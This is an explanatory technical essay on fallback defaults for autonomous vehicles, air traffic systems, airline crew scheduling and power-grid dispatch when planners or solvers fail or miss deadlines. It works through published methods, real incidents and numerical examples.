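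Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write this kind of rule in general form. The system calculates a safety value V for its current state x and uses the normal controller while

V(x) ≥ δ,

where δ is a safety margin. Otherwise it uses the backup. The same switch can cover missed deadlines by treating a late command as a failed one. However, the backup may be unable to recover from some states that a more capable controller could handle. The main controller then has to avoid those states too, which can make the whole system slower or more cautious.

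CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, keeps whole plans in reserve. David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin developed it at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s. A planner with no guaranteed finishing time writes rules such as "if an obstacle is within 2 metres, brake", and a separate program runs them on a fixed schedule. For each possible failure, the planner calculates how soon it could happen and schedules the relevant test often enough to prevent it. For example, if an obstacle could hit a robot 0.8 seconds after coming into view, and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the program must check for obstacles at least every 0.3 seconds.

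The current rules keep running while the planner works on new ones, but they may not cover an unexpected situation. Later versions of CIRCA could therefore store extra plans in a cache. The time to failure determines which plans the system needs in advance. Suppose planning takes up to 10 seconds. If an engine fault could cause a crash within 4 seconds, the response has to be in the cache, but if a fuel leak leaves 20 minutes, the planner can work out a response after the leak is detected.

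### The fail-safe trajectory argument

A vehicle can also include a verified stopping manoeuvre in every plan. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) present the safety argument as a proof by induction, which shows that the first step is safe and that each safe step leads to another.

The vehicle begins in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. While it drives, the planner looks for a new plan that combines the motion for the next cycle with an ending that would take the vehicle from there to a safe state. If the planner finds one in time and the whole plan passes the safety check, the vehicle adopts it. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the ending it already has. In both cases it follows a verified path, so it is safe at the next step too.

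This resembles the shifted-plan proof in model predictive control, except that the plan only has to be safe and doesn't have to improve an objective at every step. A missed deadline may therefore delay the journey, but the vehicle still has a safe action.

The cost of this guarantee is clear road. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, plans every 0.5 seconds and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A new plan has to cover half a second of driving and then a full stop:

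15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The car therefore needs 30 metres of verified road ahead whenever it adopts a plan at this speed. The table shows what happens if the planner finishes the second plan on time but not the third:

| Time (seconds) | Position (metres) | Event | Where the current plan would stop the car (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The car adopts plan A | 30 |
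| 0.5 | 7.5 | Plan B is ready, and the car adopts it | 37.5 |
| 1 | 15 | Plan C is late, and the car starts the braking part of plan B | 37.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | The car comes to a stop | 37.5 |

The planner starts work on plan B at time 0, when that plan's stopping point is 37.5 metres away. The sensors therefore need a range of at least 37.5 metres, even though each plan is only 30 metres long.

Cutting the planning time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds shortens the plan only from 30 metres to 25.5, because most of the distance is for braking. Doubling the speed to 30 metres per second lengthens the plan to 105 metres. Slowing down is therefore often a more effective way to guarantee a safe stop than buying a faster computer.

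Harder braking shortens the plan, but passengers dislike it. Gentler braking takes longer, and the planner has to allow for everywhere other road users could go in that time. From 9 metres per second, a car takes 2.25 seconds to stop at 4 metres per second squared, and 4.5 seconds at half that rate. Another vehicle at 14 metres per second would travel 31.5 metres in the first case and 63 in the second. The planner would therefore reject more plans with gentler braking, and the car would drive more cautiously. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

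### Precomputing where the vehicle could go

The argument holds only if the planner can verify a plan quickly. Reachability-based trajectory design (RTD) does most of the computation for this before the journey. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) applies RTD to a simulated passenger car.

Their planner chooses only two numbers, a speed and a rate of turn. For each combination, the team calculated in advance a region that contains every place any part of the car could reach, allowing for errors in steering and speed control. The region must also leave enough room for the car to brake.

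During the journey, the program represents each obstacle by points around its edge, no more than 10 centimetres apart. It looks for a speed and rate of turn whose region contains none of these points. The car is much wider than the gaps, so it cannot slip between two points and hit the obstacle. The program also adds a 5-centimetre buffer because a corner of the car could still extend slightly into a gap. If the program finds no new combination within 0.5 seconds, the car brakes inside the region already verified.

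The team tested the method on ten versions of a one-kilometre track, each with 20 stationary obstacles. They compared it with a planner based on rapidly exploring random trees (RRT), which tries random manoeuvres and builds on the usable ones, and with GPOPS-II, a commercial solver for nonlinear control problems. In a second experiment, they gave both of these planners more time.

| Planner | Time allowed for each plan | Average share of track completed | Crashes | Safe stops before the end |
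|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 0.5 seconds | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| RRT | 0.5 seconds | 13% | 1 | 9 |
| RRT | 5 seconds | 31% | 0 | 10 |
| GPOPS-II | 0.5 seconds | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| GPOPS-II | Extra time (average used: 3.71 seconds) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The single crash shows why a default has to be ready in advance. The RRT planner also looked for a braking path in every cycle, but it had to find one by random search before the deadline, and it crashed the one time it failed. Under the 0.5-second limit, GPOPS-II never produced a plan in time, so the car never moved and never crashed. With extra time it completed every track, but a real car at 15 metres per second would travel about 56 metres during an average GPOPS-II calculation.

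RTD took 0.09 seconds on average. Some of its advantage came from the small number of choices it considered rather than from its default. The same team set up all three planners, and the others might have done better with more tuning. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that shortcuts could reduce the number of constraints for GPOPS-II, but the shortcuts would have to be specific to the track or the obstacles.

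The method can work for drones too. In *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design*, Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan (2019) simulated a drone that plans three seconds of flight at a time. Each plan reaches peak speed after one second and then slows to a hover. The drone has 0.75 seconds to find the next plan, and if it fails, it finishes the current one. It flew at up to 5 metres per second through 500 cluttered, randomly generated environments without crashing.

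### Moving obstacles and the question of fault

Stopping does not guarantee safety when other things can move, because an inattentive driver can still hit a stopped car. Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, therefore prove that a robot is not at fault, which is a weaker guarantee than the absence of collisions. They count a robot as at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving, so a stationary robot is never at fault.

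Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD) has been extended to moving obstacles, with a proof that the robot is never at fault in a collision if it starts with a suitable plan, its sensors see far enough and its predictions are correct. The extended method was tested in thousands of simulations and on two real machines, a Segway and a small electric vehicle.

The required sensor range grows quickly when obstacles move. In the earlier example, the car would come to a stop under the new plan four seconds after the calculation starts. It travels 37.5 metres in that time, and an oncoming car at 15 metres per second travels 60 metres, so the sensors need a range of at least 97.5 metres. Vaskov and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which they assume that both cars keep moving at full speed throughout. This gives 120 metres before any allowance for measurement errors.

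This definition of fault would also allow a robot to stop immediately in front of a following vehicle. The researchers note that a stricter definition could require the robot to leave others enough room to brake or swerve. The guarantee would then also depend on assumptions about how quickly people react.

### A fallback on the streets of San Francisco

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a self-driving car on public roads in San Francisco. Its main planner was a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving. Before the car followed a planned path, a rule-based program checked whether the car could physically drive it, whether it obeyed traffic rules and whether it was likely to cause a collision. If the path failed a check, the program generated fallback paths, including emergency stops, and chose the acceptable one closest to the original.

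Over more than 150 miles on public roads, with human safety drivers on board, the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. It took over because of failed checks rather than missed deadlines, so this figure doesn't measure how often a planner runs out of time. But it shows that a fallback can be a regular part of driving, so its everyday behaviour matters.

The team also compared the system with and without the fallback in simulation:

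| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Neural network alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Excessively slow driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback prevented 95% of collisions but made the car drive slowly and hesitantly more often. There was still one collision every 217 miles, although the team counted passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road as a collision. The road test was too short to measure such a rate reliably.

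Some of the remaining failures came from the checks. Vitelli and colleagues describe a simulated case in which the neural network brought the car close to the lane boundary just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. Its collision check used predictions of what other vehicles were likely to do, but the fail-safe argument holds only if the plan is safe for everything they could do within the designer's assumptions.

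### Three defaults for a planner that times out

*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* proposes three defaults for missed deadlines. For the first, the solver starts with only the edges of the road and gradually adds the obstacles over 20 stages. If time runs out, the program tests the latest solution against the real constraints and uses it if it passes.

The second default reuses the rest of the previous plan, with a quick correction for the difference between the car's actual and expected positions. The third is a path that stops the car inside the permitted driving area. A separate controller can calculate this path while the main planner is still working, so it comes closest to the independence a default should have.

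*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* compares these with two simpler controllers in simulation. In the first test, the car had to steer sharply around two stationary obstacles. Both simpler controllers failed. The version that reused its previous plan completed both turns but got stuck in the narrow section. The version with the stopping path finished by braking repeatedly, and the staged version finished smoothly with little braking. In the second test, the car had plenty of room to overtake a slower vehicle, and all five controllers succeeded.

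Braking helped in the first test partly because it made the next planning problem easier, so the main planner could recover. A default can therefore make later planning easier as well as keep a vehicle safe while the solver is late. But the researchers imitated the time limit by capping the solver at 30 iterations, so the tests don't show whether each default would be ready on time in a real vehicle.

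### Planning with the default in mind

A main planner that does not account for its default can trigger it unnecessarily. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 metres per second. The crest reduced the distance the car could see from 50 metres to 15. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 11 metres per second or less.

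A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car behind a crest. Adding a safety check prevented the collision, but only through emergency braking, which happened even when the road was empty. The car then accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again. The researchers' own planner accounted for the possible need to stop when choosing its speed, so it slowed down before the crest and the check never had to intervene.

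### The minimal risk condition

A vehicle that cannot continue its trip needs more than an emergency manoeuvre. It has to reach what engineers call the minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped on the shoulder of the road. According to Zheng and colleagues, a valid fallback must reach this state within a limited time, remain safe on the way and then stay there.

The nearest stopping place may not be a safe default. Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop as safe on an urban road as long as the car does not need to cross or join another lane. At a junction, the car could stop in the path of other traffic. Suppose it approaches at 6 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 4.5 metres to stop. Once it is less than 4.5 metres from the junction, it can no longer stop in time, and its fail-safe trajectory must take it all the way across.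 Before the car reaches that point, the planner has to verify that the gap in traffic is long enough for it to cross.

Reaching the shoulder can also require equipment that has just failed. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" for a car that has lost all external positioning in a power failure. It uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors. A designer might prepare several manoeuvres, such as one that reaches the shoulder if the cameras still work and one that stops in the lane if they don't.

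The mathematical definition does not specify which places count as safe. That may depend on the road, the traffic and the law. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers rarely connect their fail-safe methods to regulators' definitions of a minimal risk condition. The value of a proof that a car will always reach its chosen stopping state therefore depends on how safe that state is.

### When the premises fail

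Like the shifted-plan proof, the induction needs a safe start, and a planner that restarts while the car is moving may not have one. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, would hit it at 5 metres per second even with perfect braking at 5 metres per second squared. A system that might restart during a journey therefore needs a backup that survives the restart, for instance on a separate computer.

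Predictions also have to cover what other road users actually do. The planner that Nyberg and colleagues describe assumes that other drivers follow the traffic rules, while Orzechowski and colleagues allow for hidden vehicles travelling at up to 110% of the speed limit. In one of their simulations, a shipping container hid traffic on the road the car was about to join. The car slowed until it could see far enough, and gave way to a vehicle that appeared from behind the container.

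But the check can pass an unsafe manoeuvre if a driver on that road is going much faster than the designers assumed. With a limit of 14 metres per second, the planner allows for speeds up to 15.4, so it assumes a vehicle just beyond its 50-metre view would take at least 3.2 seconds to arrive, and a 3-second manoeuvre would pass. A driver at 20 metres per second would arrive in 2.5 seconds, while the car was still in the way. Designers can allow for higher speeds, but the car will then have to wait for longer gaps or slow down even more at blind junctions.

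Perception errors cause the same problem. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car detects everything in its line of sight. They suggest treating a small margin of the visible area as hidden, but this helps only if the margin covers the sensors' mistakes. If a camera misses a cyclist in the middle of the road, the planner can verify a path through the cyclist.

The brakes have to work as well as the model assumes. If the car in the 30-metre example can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it will still be moving at 6.7 metres per second, or 24 km/h, when it reaches the end of the verified road. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond would use up another 3 metres. Vaskov and colleagues assume the brakes respond without delay and point out that designers have to extend the plan if there is a delay.

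Ice can undermine the main planner and its default at the same time. If both use a model of a dry road, the independent check will approve a stopping distance that is far too short. Zheng and colleagues warn that a safety system's guarantees are only as reliable as its model. At 15 metres per second, halving the available braking from 5 to 2.5 metres per second squared lengthens a stopping plan from 30 metres to 52.5. The vehicle must therefore estimate its grip while driving and slow down before it needs the default.

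## When the default does harm

A default can also do harm when the brakes, tyres and road are all as the designers expected. In four well-documented cases, a driverless taxi dragged an injured pedestrian, a fleet of driverless taxis blocked city streets, an air traffic system's backup failed within seconds of its primary, and an airline lost track of its crews. The airline case comes closest to a solver running out of time, because its scheduling software could not keep up with events. The other three had different triggers. All four are relevant to planners with deadlines because a fallback can do the same damage whatever triggers it.

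### The wrong default for the situation

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 35 km/h and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her at about 30 km/h. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off to get out of traffic and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h.

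In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) published an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. After a collision, the car could either make an emergency stop or pull over in the outermost lane, depending partly on where on the car the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It classified the collision as a less severe side impact and selected the pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop.

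Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, and nothing in its account suggests that a calculation ran out of time. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a simpler default, an immediate stop, 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car came to rest three seconds later. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

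Pulling over is often sensible because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash, but pulling over with a person under the car is much worse than staying in the lane unnecessarily. Suppose staying does 1 unit of harm on average, while pulling over with a person under the car does 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. A brief view of one leg is too much evidence of a person to put the probability that low. On a railway crossing, the harm from staying could be far greater, and the same calculation might favour moving.

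Zheng and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that respond to a known situation from plans that keep several options open until the situation becomes clear. The first kind depends on the software having identified the situation correctly. After an unexplained impact, a car can stand still for a few seconds and still pull over later, but pulling over at once may do harm before the situation is clear.

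Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving system. The remedy was a software update to the collision detection system. According to the company, the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the updated software.

### Hundreds of defaults at once

A default that works for one car can fail when hundreds of cars use it together. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog.

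Waymo (2026) and the city's transport agency (SFMTA, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026) each describe what happened in a filing to the state regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals in the area go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
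| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, some of which were due to ordinary congestion. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

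The human backup was overloaded too. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* said that the effect on local connectivity delayed some confirmations. The power cut therefore increased the number of requests and slowed the answers.

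A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can stall. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request once every 40 minutes, which adds up to 20 a minute. In a blackout, each moving car sends one every 10 minutes.

The 800 cars now produce 80 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 40, so a queue forms. It grows until only 400 cars are still moving, because 400 cars produce 40 requests a minute. The other 400 stand still, each for about 10 minutes at a time. With 1,600 cars and the same assistants, 400 would still be moving and 1,200 would be waiting, for about half an hour each.

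In the model with 800 cars, halving the number of requests per car would remove most of the queue. As one remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars request fewer confirmations there. It has also added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge the company could handle. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city.

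Extra assistants would not solve every problem. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic police officer as saying that at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service were affected. Many had stopped in the middle of the road. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. Some stopped on the city's ring roads, where other vehicles hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries, but one passenger was stuck on an elevated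 road for nearly two hours.

By early September, Baidu had still not published the cause or the details of its fixes (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026), so the account of the lost connection remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the cars needed the network both to drive and to get help after they stopped. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, addresses this weakness by requiring a vehicle to handle the situation with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

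### A backup with the same flaw

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, lost both its primary flight-planning system and the backup within 20 seconds. A single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris triggered the failure. The plan included a location that shared its name with another elsewhere in the world, and the software could not identify which part of the route crossed the UK. Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage* explains that the primary system then stopped and handed over to the backup. The backup ran into the same problem with the same flight plan and stopped as well.

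A duplicate system mainly protects against failures that affect one machine, such as a broken power supply. Suppose each of two systems fails on one flight plan in a million. If the failures were independent, both would fail on the same plan once in a trillion plans. If 1% of the failures had a shared cause, both would fail about once in 100 million plans, 10,000 times as often. With identical software and identical input, nearly every software failure affects both systems.

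Stopping was defensible when the software could not interpret a flight plan, because wrong data could have misled controllers. But the default also stopped the software from processing all the other plans. A narrower default could set aside the faulty plan, alert a person and continue with the rest. The alert is essential because without it controllers might not know that the flight was coming.

The next fallback was manual processing. The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos* reports that capacity fell from 800 flight plans an hour to about 60. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* breaks this down into roughly 300,000 with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of over three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays.

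A junior engineer on site began checks immediately, but 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted a more senior engineer, according to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024). The senior engineer then tried to work remotely, but the system could not readily verify the login details. Relying on this engineer therefore also meant relying on the login to work during a failure.

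The independent review made 34 recommendations. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* highlights involving suppliers earlier and reviewing the technical documentation. Both would shorten the time staff spend on the manual fallback, which may be more realistic than finding enough people to process 800 plans an hour by hand.

### Answers that arrive after the facts have changed

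Southwest Airlines' default for bad weather was to cancel some flights in advance. It did so as a winter storm approached in December 2022, but the storm was worse and more widespread than the airline had expected, and Southwest cancelled many more at short notice. Each cancellation can leave pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city, and Southwest used SkySolver, an automated crew-assignment system, to find them new flights.

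The late cancellations overwhelmed Southwest's crew-scheduling system because new changes arrived faster than the airline could process them. In Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, Southwest executive Watterson explains that the airline had no way to catch up once the system was behind. The system had not yet recorded earlier changes to crews' schedules, so it could not properly assign crews to new flights. No public account shows that an individual calculation hit a time limit.

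Old records are especially harmful when a plan needs several people. Suppose each crew member has a 10% chance of a schedule change every hour, independently of the others, and a plan uses records that are two hours old. Each record then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of still being correct. For a flight that needs five people, the chance that all five records are correct is 0.81⁵, or about 35%. With records only 15 minutes old, that chance would be about 88%. A solver could find the optimal assignment from the old records and still produce a plan that fails for most flights.

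Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation's *Southwest hit with 140mn fine after storm cancellations*. Every cancellation created more work for the crew planner, whereas braking in the vehicle simulations described earlier made the planner's next problem easier.

People at the airline disagreed about how much to blame the software. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, told investors that SkySolver had performed as it should, but that the event had shown it also needed to solve problems that were already in the past. According to Insider Monkey's *Southwest Airlines Co. (NYSE:LUV) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, Jordan added that the supplier, GE, had produced a fix that was being tested, and another speaker for the airline expected the upgrade to be in use within a few weeks. The pilots' union told the Senate Commerce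 Committee that other airlines had used the same product during the storm without trouble, and blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and patchwork of systems. These explanations are compatible, because a tool that works well at other airlines can still fail at one that sends it more late changes than it can handle.

### When stopping is impossible

The robotaxi defaults all relied on the car being able to stand still. An aircraft in flight cannot do this, so its default has to keep controlling it at least until it has landed. Zheng and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that end the task, such as driving to the roadside, from filters that correct unsafe commands while the task continues.

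For example, a small fixed-wing drone might circle when its planner fails. At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, it flies a circle about 140 metres across. It can repeat this circle without a new plan if the designers have allowed for wind and checked that the space is clear. If the drone held its last command instead, it would fly another 1.2 kilometres in a minute and might hit a hill.

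Circling is safe only for a limited time. If the battery has 20 minutes left and the flight to the nearest landing site takes 12, the drone can circle for at most 8 minutes, less a reserve. The default must include a stored route to the landing site and a rule for when to leave. If several drones lose the same network and circle at the same point, they need different altitudes, or the default could cause a collision.

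When its air traffic flight-planning system failed in 2023, NATS closed the system to maintain safety and continued its service manually, as ADS's *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023) reports. Staff could delay flights that had not yet departed, but aircraft already in the air still needed controllers. The default for such a system is to accept fewer new flights while continuing to serve those already in the air, which works only if the remaining capacity covers everything that cannot wait.

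A plan from an unfinished search is also more attractive when the vehicle cannot stop and wait. If a solver has found a feasible route to an airport that is 10% longer than the proven lower bound, flying it may be much safer than burning fuel while the solver looks for a shorter one.

### Whether a known default is easier to trust

Defenders of defaults can reply that engineers can test a fixed action thoroughly in advance, whereas nobody knows what plan an interrupted solver will return. This is a good argument for simple defaults. Engineers can measure a car's stopping distance at every speed, on wet and dry roads and with worn brakes, but they cannot test every path that a solver might produce.

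The four cases are also weak evidence of how often defaults fail, because they are well known for having gone wrong. In the simulations by Vitelli and colleagues, a fallback prevented 95% of collisions. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals, and nobody knows how many collisions would have occurred if they had never waited for confirmation.

But testing the action does not test the decision to use it. Cruise's car was able to pull over, but it should not have done so in that situation. Rare situations are hard to find by driving. After the crash, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Even at the higher rate, a million miles of test driving would have had less than a 10% chance of including one.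 Once Cruise knew what to look for, it searched past driving data and simulated comparable collisions, finishing this review in about three weeks.

Nobody can test an unfinished plan before the solver produces it, but a program can check the plan before using it, as described earlier. Suppose a crew solver stops after assigning crews to 80 of 100 flights. If the 80 assignments pass a check against current records, flying those 80 is probably better than cancelling all 100. The check proves little if the records are hours old.

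The safer choice depends on what the designers and the program can establish about each option. Even a default tested for years may be wrong for the present situation, so the program should check it against current information whenever time allows. If both the default and the unfinished plan pass this check, the program can choose the one with the better objective value. If there is no time to check either, the tested default is usually safer, if its tests included the conditions in which it will take over.

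Those conditions are often missing from a test of one machine on an ordinary day. The failures above suggest some more demanding tests:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Suits the context | Give the software wrong or missing sensor data and see which default it chooses |
| Works for many units at once | Trigger the default in every simulated vehicle in a district, including vehicles that block each other |
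| Independent of the primary | Send the backup the exact input that stopped the primary, then cut the power and network they share |
| Enough human capacity | Send remote staff the requests of the whole fleet during a night shift and time their answers |
| Still works after years of disuse | Run the fallback on a schedule, with real logins, phone numbers and manuals |
| Allows a return to normal | Restart with a backlog and outdated records, and measure how long recovery takes |

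Regular exercises matter because a fallback can deteriorate unnoticed. NATS's automatic processing had never switched itself off since the system entered service in 2018, so staff had little chance to discover the login problem in normal work. Exercises also carry risks, particularly on public roads or in a live control room. Designers can start in simulation or with a copy of the system, then test the real one at a quiet time with the primary system ready to take over.

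### The way back to normal

A fallback can continue to do harm after the original fault is gone, because work piles up while the fallback is running. Suppose 500 flight plans arrive every hour and staff can process 60 by hand. After three hours, 1,320 plans are waiting. If the automatic system then returns with a capacity of 800 an hour, it can clear 300 plans from the backlog each hour and needs another 4.4 hours to finish. If 800 plans arrived every hour, it would never catch up, and the operator would have to cancel some flights or move them to quieter hours.

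Clearing the backlog in order may also be a mistake, because some of the requests will be out of date. An airline in Southwest's position could first find out where every crew member is, briefly freeze further changes and then plan from the new records. This delays the restart, but otherwise the solver would keep assigning crew based on outdated locations.

A vehicle also needs a rule for when its main planner can take over again. If it switches back after a single punctual plan, it may soon have to brake again. A planner that misses 20% of its deadlines at random has an 80% chance of producing one punctual plan, but only about an 11% chance of producing ten in a row. Requiring ten in a row therefore usually keeps such a planner from taking over too soon. At ten plans a second, this delays a healthy planner by only one second.

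Fleets can return in stages so that a second failure affects fewer vehicles. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to park and then called them back to their depots in waves. In Wuhan, Apollo Go resumed service after about four months, at first only in some outlying districts, where FintecDaily says traffic is lighter and roads are simpler. Quiet districts are a sensible place to start, but they place little load on the cloud platform and the remote staff. An operator that wants to know whether a whole fleet can cope with another lost connection still has to test that before resuming service in busy districts.

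## What power grids do when dispatch software misses its deadline

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second, or the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its normal value of 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. A large enough drift makes power plants disconnect themselves. The plants therefore have to keep running on some default when the software that directs them is late.

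Grid operators solve two main optimisation problems. The first is solved the day before, when a scheduling program uses branch and bound to decide which plants will run and when. Operators often stop it at a time limit or once the optimality gap is small enough, and the loss can be minor. According to the California Independent System Operator's presentation *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), wholesale electricity there cost $8.46 billion in 2025, or about $23 million a day. If the solver's objective were of that size, stopping at a gap of 0.1% would waste at most about $23,000 a day.

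During the day, a second program sets the output of the plants that are already running, usually every five minutes, in a process called economic dispatch. It looks for the cheapest way to meet the demand expected a few minutes ahead without overloading power lines or making plants change their output too quickly. When it doesn't produce a solution in time, the procedures in Texas and California use earlier or simpler instructions rather than whatever the solver has found so far.

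### Texas: emergency base points

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of Texas. Its dispatch program gives each plant a base point, which is the plant's target output in megawatts. The manual for ERCOT's real-time control desk, effective from 5 December 2025, sets out what happens when these instructions stop arriving (ERCOT, 2025).

A separate program, the Resource Limit Calculator, checks how old the latest dispatch solution is. After 425 seconds without a new one, the system automatically switches to emergency base points. This limit is a 125-second setting plus 300 seconds that the software adds. ERCOT normally dispatches about every five minutes, so the default starts roughly two minutes after a new solution was due. While it is active, the system blocks all dispatch solutions from reaching the market, so a late one can't send the plants conflicting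 instructions.

The operator first tries to run the dispatch program by hand. If it fails again and emergency base points have started, the operator calls technical support and then uses a hotline to issue a formal warning, called a "Watch", to the companies that represent the plants. One colleague posts a notice on ERCOT's website and another calls the transmission companies.

The grid can also fall back on a faster control system. Some plants and batteries provide regulation, a reserve that ERCOT's computers adjust every few seconds to correct the frequency. Regulation can cover the difference between an old dispatch and current demand, but only until it runs out. Suppose that 400 megawatts of upward regulation are available, demand rises by 40 megawatts a minute, and the last dispatch matched demand exactly when it took effect. After 425 seconds, regulation is covering 283 megawatts, and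 the remaining 117 will last less than three minutes.

The operator therefore watches the regulation margin and, when it gets too small, enters the number of megawatts by which emergency base points should rise or fall. In the example, an increase of 283 megawatts would let regulation return to zero, restoring its full range. The entry resets to zero once committed, so the operator has to make a new one each time demand shifts again. This keeps supply and demand in balance, but a person choosing one total cannot also search for the cheapest combination of plants.

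Emergency base points start automatically, but the operator has to end them. Once the dispatch program produces valid solutions again, the operator removes the emergency flag and cancels the Watch in a second hotline call, while colleagues withdraw the notice and tell the transmission companies. The guidelines are to keep the frequency within 0.09 hertz of its scheduled value during the failure and within 0.05 hertz during the return to normal. The procedure does not require a minimum number of consecutive valid solutions, so the operator has to judge whether the program has recovered.

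A timer can detect only that a solution is missing. If the dispatch program receives bad data, it may deliver wrong solutions on time, and the operator has to notice and switch on emergency base points manually. The manual also covers failures that disable the default itself:

| Failure | What still works | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No new dispatch for 425 seconds | Regulation and emergency base points | Emergency base points, automatically |
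| Bad input data | Regulation and emergency base points | Emergency base points, after the operator activates them |
| Resource Limit Calculator fails | Regulation | Emergency base points, with manual action by the operator |
| Frequency control fails | The dispatch calculation, but not regulation or emergency base points | One company's plants hold the frequency |
| Dispatch and frequency control both fail | None of these | One company's plants hold the frequency |

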